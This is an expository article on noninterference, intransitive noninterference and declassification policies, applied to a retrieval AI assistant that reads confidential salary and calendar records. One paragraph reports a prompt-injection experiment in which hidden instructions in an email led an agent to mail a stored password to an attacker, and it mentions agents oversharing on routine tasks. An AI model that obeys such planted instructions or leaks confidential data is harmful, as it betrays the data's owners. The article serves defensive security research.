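# Intransitive noninterference and declassification policies for AI agents that retrieve confidential data

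## What a retrieval agent reveals and what noninterference demands

Information-flow security studies where information goes once a program has read it. Its strictest requirement, noninterference, is that what one party to a system does or holds must make no difference to what another party observes. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) formalized this requirement in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Researchers have since looked for ways to allow some flows from secret to public while forbidding the rest. Intransitive noninterference restricts the path a secret must take to become public. Other policies restrict what may be released, who may release it, and when. Such deliberate release is usually called declassification.

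An AI agent that answers questions from confidential documents has to reveal something about them to be useful. But it answers in free-form text, where one sentence can include both a fact that the owner agreed to release and a fact that the owner did not. It is unclear whether developers of such applications can state precisely which disclosures they have authorised.

### How a retrieval agent works

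In a small example, a personnel assistant can search a store of records that holds four salaries, in thousands: Ana 40, Ben 50, Cem 60 and Dana 90. The store also holds Dana's calendar, including the reasons for her absences. Under the company's rule, any employee may learn only the team's average salary, which is 60, and one free slot for a meeting with Dana.

The assistant is a retrieval agent, meaning a language model that fetches documents from a store, reads them, and then answers or calls tools. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, divide the basic process into indexing, retrieval and generation. In this company it would run as follows:

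1. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts the personnel documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for passages with similar meanings. The vectors go into a database.
2. An employee types a question, such as what the team earns on average. The software converts the question into a vector too.
3. The software fetches the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. Here those would be the four salary records.
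4. It pastes the passages into the model's context (the text the model works from), together with the question and the operator's standing instructions.
5. The model writes an answer, or else a tool call.

*Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool call as structured output that names a tool and supplies its parameters. The surrounding software intercepts the call, runs the tool (to search a calendar or send an email, for example) and adds the result to the context. The model then continues, and can repeat this loop many times, choosing the searches itself. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on privacy rules for document retrieval, notes that nobody therefore knows in advance which documents an agent will access. So the company cannot approve the assistant's answers by approving a list of inputs.

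Bodea and colleagues count five places where such a system can leak: the stored documents, the vector database, the retrieved passages, the answer, and the user's own prompt. Logs and caches increase the risk from answers and prompts, since an answer about Dana's absence can reappear in somebody else's session. An agent with tools can also leak through emails, calendar entries and messages to other agents. A "sink" is any such destination outside the protected system. Good storage security removes much of the risk in the documents and the database. Answers and tool calls are harder to secure because their purpose is to carry information out.

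Lampson (1973) described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Even if a customer blocks every unauthorised form of access, a service that is given confidential data can still pass it on. For example, the service's owner must get a copy of the customer's bill, so the service can encode the data in it. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, though Lampson thought that reducing it to zero would take more far-reaching measures. An assistant's answer can leak data in the same way, and its form is unrestricted.

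Evertz and colleagues tested whether an agent would leak data through its tools. They connected it to Google Mail and Google Drive and asked it to summarise the latest email. The email contained hidden instructions to find a certain file and mail its contents to the attacker. The file held a four-digit password. They made 100 attempts on each of two Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and the agent sent out the password in 99% of attempts. Agents have also overshared during routine tasks with no attacker involved, according to several studies cited in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026).

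To count leaks in their wider experiments, Evertz and colleagues planted a fixed secret string and checked whether it appeared in a message the attacker could see. They chose this test because sensitivity depends on context and language models paraphrase, and they call it a conservative lower bound. It would miss a message like "Dana earns half as much again as Cem" from the personnel assistant, which contains neither salary but lets anyone who knows that Cem earns 60 work out that Dana earns 90.

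### Labels and their ordering

An older approach puts a label on each piece of data, recording who may read it, and then orders the labels. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, wrote $A \to B$ when information with label $A$ may flow to a place with label $B$, and $A \oplus B$ for the label on anything computed from both. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, for instance, a result that mixes medical and financial data may go only to a place that carries both marks. Denning also argued that the relation has to be transitive. If data may move from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, then forbidding the direct move from $A$ to $C$ is inconsistent, since two permitted copies in a row have the same effect. (Intransitive policies give up exactly this assumption.)

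*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) had already laid the foundations of a model that later relied on such an ordering. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) reduces the model to two rules. Users may read only what their clearance covers, and a program working at a secret level may not write to anything less secret. Without the second rule, a malicious program could read a secret file and copy it into a public one. That rule exempts "trusted" subjects, meaning users or programs that the operator relies on to put information only where it belongs.

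Both models are still in use. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, starts from them and describes a system in which the label on the AI model's context combines the labels of everything the model has read. In the personnel assistant, the context takes on the salary label as soon as the four records arrive. An ordinary employee's screen does not have that label, so the assistant may not send the answer there. The label is the same whether the answer is "60" or "Dana earns 90", so the ordering cannot distinguish the two.

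### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer started from what users can see instead of from labels on files. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. The test is to delete the first group's commands from the history and check whether the second group could notice.

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) defines noninterference for a machine with states, actions and outputs. When someone performs action $a$ in state $s$, the machine moves to state $step(s,a)$ and returns $output(s,a)$. Each action $a$ belongs to a security domain $dom(a)$, which is a party or component of the system. A policy is a relation between domains, where $u \leadsto v$ means that $u$ may interfere with $v$, and $u \not\leadsto v$ means that it may not. Every domain may interfere with itself.

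Now take a sequence of actions $\alpha$ and a domain $v$. The function $purge(\alpha, v)$ strikes out every action by a domain that may not interfere with $v$ and leaves the others in order. With $\Lambda$ for the empty sequence and $\circ$ for joining sequences, its definition is

$$purge(\Lambda, v) = \Lambda$$

$$purge(a \circ \alpha, v) = \begin{cases} a \circ purge(\alpha, v) & \text{if } dom(a) \leadsto v \\ purge(\alpha, v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

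Write $test(\alpha, a)$ for the output of action $a$ after the machine has run through $\alpha$ from its initial state. The system is secure for the policy if, for every $\alpha$ and every $a$,

$$test(\alpha, a) = test(purge(\alpha, dom(a)), a).$$

Rushby suggests thinking of $a$ as an experiment that a domain performs to learn something about the past. If removing the forbidden actions from the history ever changes the result, information about those actions has reached the domain.

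In the personnel example, let HR be the domain that enters the records and Staff another domain, with HR $\not\leadsto$ Staff. In the history $\alpha$, HR enters the four salaries, so purging $\alpha$ for Staff leaves the empty history. If an employee asks the assistant for the date, the reply is the same after both histories, as noninterference requires. But the reply to a question about the average salary is 60 after $\alpha$ and must be different after the empty history, which has no salaries to average. The equation therefore fails, and the assistant violates noninterference.

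Nobody can check the equation by trying every history, so in practice people verify conditions on single steps. Rushby's version of this "unwinding theorem" has three conditions, based on which states look alike to a given domain. First, states that look alike to a domain must return the same output to that domain's actions. Second, they must still look alike after the same action is taken in both. Third, if one domain may not interfere with another, its actions must leave the state looking the same to the other. The assistant breaks these conditions in one step. Suppose HR raises Dana's salary from 90 to 94. If the states before and after look alike to Staff, the first condition requires the same reply to the question about the average, but the replies are 60 and 61. If they do not look alike, HR's action has changed what Staff can see, which violates the third condition.

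Another form of noninterference hides the values of secret data, rather than whether secret events took place as the deletion form does, so it suits a store that is already filled. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, say that varying the secret input must not cause the public output to vary. If $f$ maps the secret contents of the store to what the employee sees, with the employee's question held fixed, this means that $f(m) = f(n)$ for all possible contents $m$ and $n$. A language model that samples its words at random may give different answers in two runs on the same records, so the comparison has to be between probability distributions over answers.

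The data form compares runs, so it catches leaks that no reader of a single transcript could find. Suppose an employee asks why Dana is away. The assistant replies "on holiday" when that is the reason and "I can't discuss that" when the reason is medical. The refusal contains no medical information, but an employee who knows this pattern learns from it that Dana is not on holiday. Denning called this an implicit flow, in which a secret determines which branch a program takes and an observer can tell which branch it took. Sabelfeld and Myers observe that confidentiality is a property of the whole set of possible runs, not of any single run.

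Under the same comparison, the assistant cannot do its job. An answer that satisfies $f(m) = f(n)$ for every $m$ and $n$ is a constant, so it would be the same whatever the team earns. The assistant also cannot suggest a meeting slot, since moving one appointment in Dana's calendar can change which hour is free. Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* gives an average-salary program as an example of software that noninterference rules out. Another example is a password checker, since even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong.

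Goguen and Meseguer's approach does not cover leaks in which someone infers unauthorised information from information they are entitled to have. For example, Ana, Ben and Cem can pool their salaries, multiply the authorised average by four and subtract their total of 150 to get Dana's 90. Any rule that releases the average must either accept this leak or handle it separately.

### Why access control does not help

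Access control is not enough to keep the salary records confidential, because the assistant must read them to compute the average. Once the company grants access, access control places no limit on what the assistant writes. Sabelfeld and Myers make the general point that access control does not govern how a program uses data after reading it. Enforcing confidentiality this way would require giving access only to programs that will not leak, and access control cannot identify them. In this case the assistant is entitled to read everything in the store, so the company still has to decide what it may say.

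Unlike a simple permission on a file, Bell and LaPadula's rules also restrict writing. Rushby proved in his 1992 report that the two rules are enough for noninterference if a mechanism really enforces reading and writing rights. But an assistant that obeyed both could tell employees nothing about salaries. The company could declare it a trusted subject and exempt it from the rule on writing, but then Bell and LaPadula's model would not limit which part of the salary data reached the employee. Goguen and Meseguer objected to this kind of exemption. They thought it "unnecessarily dangerous" to admit subsystems that may use a system's resources without restriction, and wanted precise policies for how such a subsystem interacts with the rest. Their objection seems even stronger when the trusted subject is a language model.

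Payroll could also compute the average, publish 60 as a public record, and keep the assistant away from the salaries altogether. This works for a single fixed figure and is probably wise, though it means a person in payroll has made the release decision by hand. It works less well for the meeting slot, which depends on Dana's calendar at the moment of asking, so some software has to read the secret and release part of it each time.

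The company therefore needs a rule that permits these two releases and forbids the rest. Sabelfeld and Sands classify such rules by which aspect of a release they restrict. A rule about *what* limits the content, for example by allowing the average salary but no individual salaries. A rule about *who* specifies who controls the release, so that an employee cannot use a cleverly worded question to look up any salary they like. A rule about *where* confines the release to one part of the system, such as a single component through which every answer must pass. A rule about *when* ties the release to a time or an event, for example by withholding the average until the yearly pay round has closed.

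## Rushby's intransitive noninterference

Suppose the company lets salary data reach employees only through one trusted component. This rule restricts *where* a release happens, and to rely on it, the company has to show that no other path leads from the records to the employees. Intransitive noninterference defines that property exactly. Its policies allow flow from A to B and from B to C, but not directly from A to C.

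### The encryption controller and the downgrader

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes a device that sits between a computer and a network and encrypts outgoing messages. Its Red component receives plain-text messages from the computer, and its Black component sends them out. Message bodies travel from Red to Black through an encryption unit, Crypto. Headers must stay readable because the network's switches use them, so they travel through a second channel, Bypass.

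Red's software was too large and complex to verify, so it might send message bodies through Bypass unencrypted. Rushby therefore placed a "censor" in that channel, a small program that checks whether the traffic looks like legitimate headers. Rushby judged that a fairly simple censor could reduce the capacity for smuggling data to an acceptable level. Red and Black must communicate for the device to work, but security requires that their only channels be the ones through Crypto and the censor. Rushby calls this kind of requirement channel control.

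Rushby's 1992 report adds an example from military classification. Information may flow freely upward from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, but downward only through a special domain, the Downgrader. Crypto and Bypass have the same role in the encryption device, so they count as downgraders too.

Engineers had already built a downgrader of this sort, the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Upward messages went straight through, while a human "Security Watch Officer" reviewed each downward message and decided whether to release it. But the builders put the Guard on top of KSOS, an operating-system kernel that allowed only upward flow. Every downward message therefore needed trusted processes exempt from the kernel's rule, and verifying those processes took far more resources than planned. Rushby doubted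 that the kernel had contributed anything to the Guard's security.

### Why ordinary noninterference cannot express these policies

In the notation for policies, the encryption device has four permissions:

$$\text{Red} \leadsto \text{Crypto}, \quad \text{Red} \leadsto \text{Bypass}, \quad \text{Crypto} \leadsto \text{Black}, \quad \text{Bypass} \leadsto \text{Black}.$$

Everything else is forbidden, including Red $\leadsto$ Black. Under the definition based on $purge$, the device cannot work without violating this policy, even though the policy looks right. Red $\not\leadsto$ Black means that deleting all of Red's actions from the history makes no difference to Black, but all the data that Black sends comes from Red. Adding Red $\leadsto$ Black to the policy would solve this problem by permitting a direct wire between them.

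Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues illustrate the failure in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* with a small machine that has a high domain H, a downgrader D and a low domain L. The machine records only whether H has ever acted. D sees this at once, but L sees it only after D performs a downgrading action. If H acts and D then downgrades, L observes a 1. Purging that history for L deletes H's action but keeps D's, and after the purged history L observes a 0. Because the two observations differ, the definition classifies the machine as insecure, even though information reached L only by the route that the policy intended.

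Rushby concluded that intransitive policies have no useful meaning under the old definition. He considered a chain where A may interfere with B and B with C, but A may not interfere with C. If nothing A does may affect C, then the information B receives from A must not affect what B sends to C. B would have to consist of two isolated halves, one that receives information from A and one that sends information to C. It would be more natural to write the halves as two domains, and the policy on those domains is transitive.

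That leaves the transitive policies, and Rushby proved that these are exactly the multilevel security policies. A multilevel policy gives each domain a clearance from an ordered set of labels, and $u \leadsto v$ holds exactly when $clearance(u) \leq clearance(v)$. Such a policy is transitive because the ordering is. To go the other way, start from any transitive policy and group together the domains that may interfere with each other in both directions. Give each group a label, and rank one label below another when some domain in the lower group may interfere with some domain in the higher one. Transitivity guarantees that the result is a consistent ordering. (Rushby credits Denning with an essentially similar result from 1976.)

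No assignment of clearances can express a downgrader. If the labels let information flow from Store to Downgrader and from Downgrader to Public, they also let Store write directly to Public, which leaves the downgrader with no purpose.

### Deciding what to delete by looking at what came later

Goguen and Meseguer suggested in their 1982 paper that intransitive relations could specify channel control. In a second paper in 1984, they recognised that this method was incorrect and introduced several extensions. One of these was conditional noninterference, which, in Mullins's account, forbids a high level from interfering with a low one except through a dedicated downgrading level. Rushby's own early method for verifying channel control removed the permitted channels from the system and then proved that the remaining parts were isolated, but another researcher later found a subtle flaw in it.

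Rushby and Mullins both regard Haigh and Young's work at Honeywell as the first satisfactory treatment of intransitive noninterference. Haigh and Young wrote *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT* (1987) while working on the design of a secure computer, the Secure Ada Target, and needed a definition that covered its "multidomain" policies as well as its multilevel ones. They saw that whether an action may influence a domain depends on what happens after it. An action by Store should count as forbidden influence on Public only if no action by the downgrader follows.

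Haigh and Young described the test for such actions informally. Rushby wrote it out as a function, $sources(\alpha, u)$, which collects the domains from which information may reach $u$ during the sequence $\alpha$:

$$sources(\Lambda, u) = \{u\}$$

$$sources(a \circ \alpha, u) = \begin{cases} sources(\alpha, u) \cup \{dom(a)\} & \text{if } dom(a) \leadsto v \text{ for some } v \in sources(\alpha, u) \\ sources(\alpha, u) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

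The function works backwards from the end of the sequence. At each action it asks whether the acting domain may interfere with $u$, or with any domain that can still pass something on to $u$ afterwards. The "intransitive purge" then keeps exactly the actions whose domains pass this test at the moment they act:

$$ipurge(\Lambda, u) = \Lambda$$

$$ipurge(a \circ \alpha, u) = \begin{cases} a \circ ipurge(\alpha, u) & \text{if } dom(a) \in sources(a \circ \alpha, u) \\ ipurge(\alpha, u) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

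The definition of security is the old one with $ipurge$ in place of $purge$. For every sequence $\alpha$ and every action $a$,

$$test(\alpha, a) = test(ipurge(\alpha, dom(a)), a).$$

In the personnel example, let HR's changes to the salary records be actions of a domain Store. Let Downgrader be the component that publishes the average, and let employees act in a domain Public. The policy is Store $\leadsto$ Downgrader and Downgrader $\leadsto$ Public. Now take three actions in order:

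- $s_1$: HR enters the four salaries.
- $d$: the downgrader publishes the average, 60.
- $s_2$: HR raises Dana's salary from 90 to 94.

The sources for Public build up from the right:

| Part of the sequence | Sources for Public | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| empty | Public | by definition |
| $s_2$ | Public | Store may not interfere with Public |
| $d, s_2$ | Public, Downgrader | Downgrader may interfere with Public |
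| $s_1, d, s_2$ | Public, Downgrader, Store | Store may interfere with Downgrader, which acts later |

Working forwards through the sequence, $ipurge$ keeps $s_1$ because Store is among the sources in the last row, and keeps $d$ because Downgrader is among the sources in the row above. It deletes $s_2$ because Store is not a source when only $s_2$ remains. The result is $s_1, d$, whereas the ordinary purge would leave only $d$.

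An employee who now asks for the published average must get 60, the same reply as if the raise had never happened. A system that recalculated the figure from the live records would reply 61 and fail the test. If the downgrader acts again after the raise, $ipurge$ keeps all four actions, and 61 becomes a legitimate reply.

The definition handles longer chains in the same way. Suppose salary data must pass through a redaction program and then a human reviewer before it reaches the public. A change to the data counts as permitted influence only if the redaction program acts after it and the reviewer acts after that. If the reviewer acts only before the redaction program does, $ipurge$ deletes the change.

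For transitive policies, $ipurge$ and $purge$ delete the same actions, so the new definition includes the old one as a special case. Researchers have since disputed whether the new definition is strict enough for intransitive policies. Eggert and colleagues recount van der Meyden's objection that it can let an observer learn the order of events even when no downgrader knew that order.

### Checking single steps

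Rushby also proved an unwinding theorem for the new definition. The notation $s \overset{u}{\sim} t$ means that states $s$ and $t$ look alike to domain $u$. A system is secure for a policy, transitive or not, if it satisfies three conditions for all states, actions and domains. Two of the conditions are the same as in the ordinary theorem.

Output consistency governs what an action returns to the domain that performs it:

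$$s \overset{dom(a)}{\sim} t \;\Rightarrow\; output(s,a) = output(t,a).$$

Local respect rules out direct forbidden effects:

$$dom(a) \not\leadsto u \;\Rightarrow\; s \overset{u}{\sim} step(s,a).$$

Weak step consistency checks where the new information in $u$'s view comes from. It may come from what $u$ could already see and from what the acting domain could see, and from nowhere else:

$$s \overset{u}{\sim} t \;\text{ and }\; s \overset{dom(a)}{\sim} t \;\Rightarrow\; step(s,a) \overset{u}{\sim} step(t,a).$$

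The ordinary theorem instead has a stronger condition, which requires $step(s,a) \overset{u}{\sim} step(t,a)$ whenever $s \overset{u}{\sim} t$. The weak condition's extra premise allows for a downgrader. For example, two states that differ only in Dana's salary, 90 in one and 94 in the other, look alike to Public before any average is published. When the downgrader publishes the average, Public sees 60 in one case and 61 in the other, which the stronger condition forbids. The weak condition does not apply, because the two states already looked different to the downgrader.

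It still rules out a release by the wrong party. Suppose an employee's own command could copy Dana's salary onto the public page. The acting domain is then Public, and the two states look the same to Public before the command, but afterwards the page shows 90 in one and 94 in the other. A public average that updates whenever HR edits a record violates local respect instead, because an action by Store would change what Public sees.

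Rushby argued that an earlier unwinding theorem by Haigh and Young was wrong. Haigh and Young had kept the stronger step condition but changed local respect to require that no action "purgeable" with respect to a domain could alter that domain's view. Whether an action is purgeable depends on the actions that follow it, but their condition did not refer to any sequence of actions, and Rushby could not find an interpretation of it that worked.

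Rushby also gave a counterexample. Domains U and V each write a number into their own register. Domain W adds the two numbers and stores the sum in a third register, which domain X reads. The policy lets U and V interfere with W, and W with X. This system is plainly secure and passes Rushby's conditions, but it fails the stronger step condition because what X can see does not determine the sum that W stores. Counting U's and V's registers as part of X's view would make the system pass, but it would then be unclear how to tell it from an insecure one in which X reads those registers directly. Rushby thought Haigh and Young's theorem was probably either false or true only of a very small class of systems or policies.

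Because earlier attempts had gone wrong, Rushby checked the new theorem by computer with EHDM, SRI's verification system. The proof rests on 14 definitions for the noninterference model, plus one definition and six axioms for supporting theories such as lists and sets. When someone pointed out that Haigh and Young's machine model differed slightly from Rushby's, Rushby changed the specification to match theirs and reran the proofs, one of which needed a small adjustment.

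A system that meets the theorem's conditions is secure, but, as Eggert and colleagues point out, Rushby did not prove that every secure system can meet them. An engineer who cannot show that a system meets the conditions has therefore not shown that it leaks. For systems with finitely many states, Eggert and colleagues found an algorithm that directly decides whether a system satisfies the $ipurge$ definition, in time polynomial in the system's size. The best earlier bound was doubly exponential. If the system is insecure, the algorithm returns a simple counterexample.

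### Turning the policy into access rights

Engineers usually configure read and write permissions, and Rushby's Theorem 8 connects these to the policy. Treat the system's state as a set of named storage locations, each holding a value. Let $observe(u)$ be the locations that domain $u$ may read and $alter(u)$ the ones it may change. The main condition is that, for every location $n$,

$$n \in alter(u) \text{ and } n \in observe(v) \;\Rightarrow\; u \leadsto v.$$

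If one domain can write where another can read, the policy must allow the first to interfere with the second. Store writes the salary records, and the downgrader reads them. The downgrader writes the public page, which employees read. Store can't write to any location that employees can read, so the condition holds. An error log would violate the condition if HR's software wrote to it and employees could open it.

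These permissions mean nothing unless the machine obeys them, so the theorem also needs three "reference monitor assumptions":

- The output of an action depends only on locations that the acting domain may observe.
- When an action changes a location, the new value depends only on locations that the acting domain may observe.
- An action changes only locations that the acting domain may alter.

The assumption about new values applies only to locations that the action changes. An unchanged location can safely keep contents that are secret from the acting domain.

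The corresponding theorem for ordinary noninterference also requires that if $u \leadsto v$, then $v$ can observe everything that $u$ can. In the company, this would give employees read access to everything the downgrader reads, including all four salaries. The intransitive theorem drops this condition, so the downgrader can read the records without sharing its access.

Rushby's model assumes that the permissions and the policy stay fixed while the system runs. Leslie, in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference*, shows why a change matters. Suppose A may interfere with B at first, but an administrator later withdraws this permission and lets B interfere with C. The policy never allowed both flows at once, but B can still pass on what it learned earlier. In the company, an assistant that read the salaries in the morning could still reveal them in the afternoon, even if the administrator revoked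 its access to the records before opening it to employees. Leslie extends $sources$ so that it checks each action against the policy in force when the action happens.

### A kernel proved against such a policy

In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a property of this kind for seL4, a working operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among the other programs. The proof applies to the kernel's actual code, which is 8,830 lines of C. Earlier kernel proofs covered hand-written models, so the actual programs could still contain mistakes.

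An administrator divides the machine into partitions and sets up one-way channels between some of them, for example by letting one partition read a page of another's memory. From these access rights the team derived an information-flow policy, which may be intransitive. They assumed that all the software in the partitions is malicious, works together and knows the whole configuration. The kernel's scheduler decides when each partition runs, so the policy lets it influence all of them. The policy lets no partition influence the scheduler, because otherwise any partition could have sent information to any other through it.

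The team did not use $ipurge$, because the partitions in seL4 run on a fixed timetable and there is no point in hiding that another partition has run. They instead proved a variant, nonleakage, which protects the contents of partitions but not the occurrence of actions. Nonleakage compares two runs of $n$ steps whose starting states agree on the scheduler's data and on the contents of every partition that may send information to partition $p$ during those steps. It requires $p$'s contents to be the same at the end of both runs. The proof uses its own version of $sources$ to identify the partitions that may send information to $p$. Its unwinding condition, which is close to Rushby's, allows $p$'s contents after one step to depend only on $p$, the scheduler and, if the policy permits it, the partition that was running.

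The work found leaks that surprised even people who had known the kernel for years. For instance, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that gave up its reference could learn whether another partition still held one. The team closed this channel by requiring the administrator to store a spare copy of every such reference where no partition can delete it. They also required all device interrupts except the timer to be off. The effort took about 51 person-months, not counting an earlier proof of the kernel's correctness that took about 25 person-years.

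The proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler, and the kernel's assembly and start-up code are correct. It also assumes that devices cannot access memory directly and that partitions do not communicate through external devices. The proof does not cover timing. A partition can overrun its time slot by making a system call just before the slot ends, and shared caches can also leak information.

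The original proof covered 32-bit Arm processors. The seL4 Foundation reports that the company Proofcraft has now completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Heiser (2026) notes that even when a C program is correct, its users must still trust a compiler that probably has bugs.

A company could use such a kernel to put its salary store, its downgrader and its public interface in three partitions. If those assumptions hold, the company would have strong evidence that stored data can reach the public interface only through the downgrader.

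### What the downgrader may pass on

None of this restricts the content of a release. After the history $s_1, d$, the function $ipurge$ deletes nothing, so the security equation compares the history with itself and holds regardless of what employees see. The downgrader may publish "60", "Dana earns 90", or the entire salary file. Once it has acted, the policy permits all information about $s_1$ to reach employees. The conditions on single steps are no stricter, since weak step consistency lets a downgrader's action depend on anything the downgrader can observe. Similarly, an encryption device whose Crypto unit forwarded every message unencrypted would satisfy the channel-control policy.

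In a footnote to the encryption example, Rushby writes of Crypto and Bypass: "It is a separate problem to specify what those components must do." Eggert and colleagues likewise say that intransitive policies are meant to express only a system's architecture. The designer trusts each downgrader to enforce the remaining rules, and assumes it is simple enough for someone to verify that it does.

That assumption was reasonable for a censor that checks the format of packet headers. It is much less reasonable when the downgrader is a language model that reads four salaries and writes a paragraph. A proof that every answer passes through the model would not show whether an answer contains the average salary or Dana's.

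## Saying what may pass along a permitted path

A policy that rules out an answer like "Dana earns 90" has to limit both the route and what the downgrader passes along it. Chong and van der Meyden did this by attaching a function to a permitted path. They did not build on $ipurge$, because it lets through some unauthorised flows even when every downgrader works perfectly.

### Leaks that ipurge allows

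*What is intransitive noninterference?* (Roscoe and Goldsmith, 1999) proposed an alternative to Haigh and Young's definition. According to *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007), Roscoe and Goldsmith had tried and failed to use the old definition to reason formally about a downgrader. They based their alternative on determinism, which roughly requires that nothing the secret side does leaves any uncertainty in what the public side sees.

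To compare the two approaches, van der Meyden translated Rushby's machines into the process notation that Roscoe and Goldsmith used. Under one translation, one of Roscoe and Goldsmith's definitions is equivalent to the original test based on $purge$. That test is very strict about downgraders. If a payroll officer types the command "publish 60", the system passes, because purging the salary entries leaves the command in place and the page still shows 60. If a program runs the command "publish the average", as a retrieval agent would, the system fails, because the same command gives a different result once the salary entries are gone.

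Van der Meyden's own objection, which van der Meyden (2015) sets out in full, concerns the order of secret events. Suppose the company has two secret domains, Payroll and Calendar, each with its own downgrader. The policy is Payroll $\leadsto D_1 \leadsto$ Public and Calendar $\leadsto D_2 \leadsto$ Public, with no other flows. Consider four actions:

- $h_1$: Payroll changes Dana's salary.
- $h_2$: Dana enters a medical appointment in the calendar.
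- $d_1$: $D_1$ publishes the team average.
- $d_2$: $D_2$ publishes a free slot.

In the histories $h_1 h_2 d_1 d_2$ and $h_2 h_1 d_1 d_2$, each secret change comes before an action by its own downgrader, so $ipurge$ for Public keeps all four actions. The purged histories still differ, so the definition allows Public to observe a difference.

Suppose the company's web page lists the average and the free slot in the order their underlying records last changed. Employees could then see whether Dana's salary changed before or after the medical appointment. $D_1$ has access only to the salary and $D_2$ only to the appointment, so neither could have revealed the order. The web server must have got it some other way, for example by reading the records' timestamps directly, which is a bypass the policy was supposed to forbid.

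The objection rests on a principle that van der Meyden (2008) gives in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*. Anything an agent knows about other agents should be distributed knowledge among the agents that can affect it, meaning that those agents could work it out by pooling what they know. Here the two downgraders could work out that both changes happened, but not which came first.

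A single downgrader is enough to cause the problem. *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2012) describes a system in which a public user learns whether a secret action came before or after the user's own action. A page that marks the average as "changed since your last visit" would reveal this order. If the downgrader isn't allowed to know about visits, it cannot be the source of that information. If the policy also lets employees' actions reach the downgrader, the downgrader is allowed to know the order and pass it on. A retrieval agent needs this extra permission because it must receive the employee's question.

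### TA-security

Van der Meyden's replacement does not delete actions from the history. It works out the most that each domain may know after a history, and requires that the domain observe nothing beyond that. The name TA stands for "transmission of information about actions". Write $\alpha a$ for the history $\alpha$ followed by the action $a$. The function $ta_u$ gives the most that domain $u$ may know:

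$$ta_u(\Lambda) = \Lambda$$

$$ta_u(\alpha a) = \begin{cases} (ta_u(\alpha),\; ta_{dom(a)}(\alpha),\; a) & \text{if } dom(a) \leadsto u \\ ta_u(\alpha) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When a domain acts, every domain it may interfere with receives a bundle. The bundle adds the action, and everything the acting domain was entitled to know at that moment, to what the recipient already had. Other domains receive nothing. A system is TA-secure if, for every domain $u$ and all histories $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

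$$ta_u(\alpha) = ta_u(\beta) \;\Rightarrow\; u \text{ observes the same after } \alpha \text{ as after } \beta.$$

For the history $h_1 h_2 d_1 d_2$, the calculation starts with the downgraders. $D_1$ receives nothing from Calendar, so when it acts it may know $(\Lambda, \Lambda, h_1)$. Similarly, when $D_2$ acts it may know $(\Lambda, \Lambda, h_2)$. Public receives both bundles in turn:

$$ta_{Public}(h_1 h_2 d_1) = (\Lambda,\; (\Lambda, \Lambda, h_1),\; d_1)$$

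$$ta_{Public}(h_1 h_2 d_1 d_2) = \big((\Lambda,\; (\Lambda, \Lambda, h_1),\; d_1),\; (\Lambda, \Lambda, h_2),\; d_2\big).$$

For $h_2 h_1 d_1 d_2$, each downgrader again has information only about its own side's change, so the result is the same. TA-security therefore requires the web page to look the same after both histories, and the page sorted by timestamp does not meet this requirement. Public may still observe the order of $d_1$ and $d_2$, because it receives those actions directly.

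Van der Meyden proved that every system that meets Rushby's three conditions on single steps is TA-secure, and that every TA-secure system can meet them. Anyone who had verified a system with Rushby's conditions had therefore already ruled out the ordering leak. Eggert and colleagues showed that a computer can check TA-security for finite-state systems in polynomial time.

Two definitions for policies that change over time, Leslie's and a later one by Eggert and others, generalise $ipurge$. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) points out that both misclassify van der Meyden's example. It develops alternatives based on TA-security and finds that several definitions are reasonable once the policy can change.

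TA-security still lets Public learn anything the downgrader was entitled to know, even if the downgrader never looked at it. TO-security is stricter and lets Public learn only what the downgrader had observed. But Eggert and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a finite-state system satisfies this stricter definition.

### Filter functions

Even TO-security lets a downgrader that has read the salaries publish all of them. To prevent this, *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security* (Chong and van der Meyden, 2018) labels each path. The label $\top$ lets anything pass. Any other label $f$ names a filter function, and only the output of that function may pass. Each ordered pair of domains has at most one label, and the path from a domain to itself is always labelled $\top$.

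The label is only a name. A separate interpretation, $I$, says which function it stands for. If $u$ performs action $a$ after history $\alpha$, then $I(f)(\alpha, a)$ is all that $v$ may learn from this action along a path from $u$ to $v$ labelled $f$. The filtered version of $ta$ starts from $fta_u(\Lambda) = \Lambda$ and continues:

$$fta_u(\alpha a) = \begin{cases} fta_u(\alpha) & \text{if there is no path from } dom(a) \text{ to } u \\ fta_u(\alpha) \frown (fta_{dom(a)}(\alpha), a) & \text{if the path has the label } \top \\ fta_u(\alpha) \frown I(f)(\alpha, a) & \text{if the path has the label } f. \end{cases}$$

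The symbol $\frown$ appends one item to a list. If the filter returns $\Lambda$, the list stays the same, so a filter can hide the fact that the downgrader acted. A machine is FTA-compliant if domain $u$ observes the same thing after $\alpha$ as after $\beta$ whenever $fta_u(\alpha) = fta_u(\beta)$.

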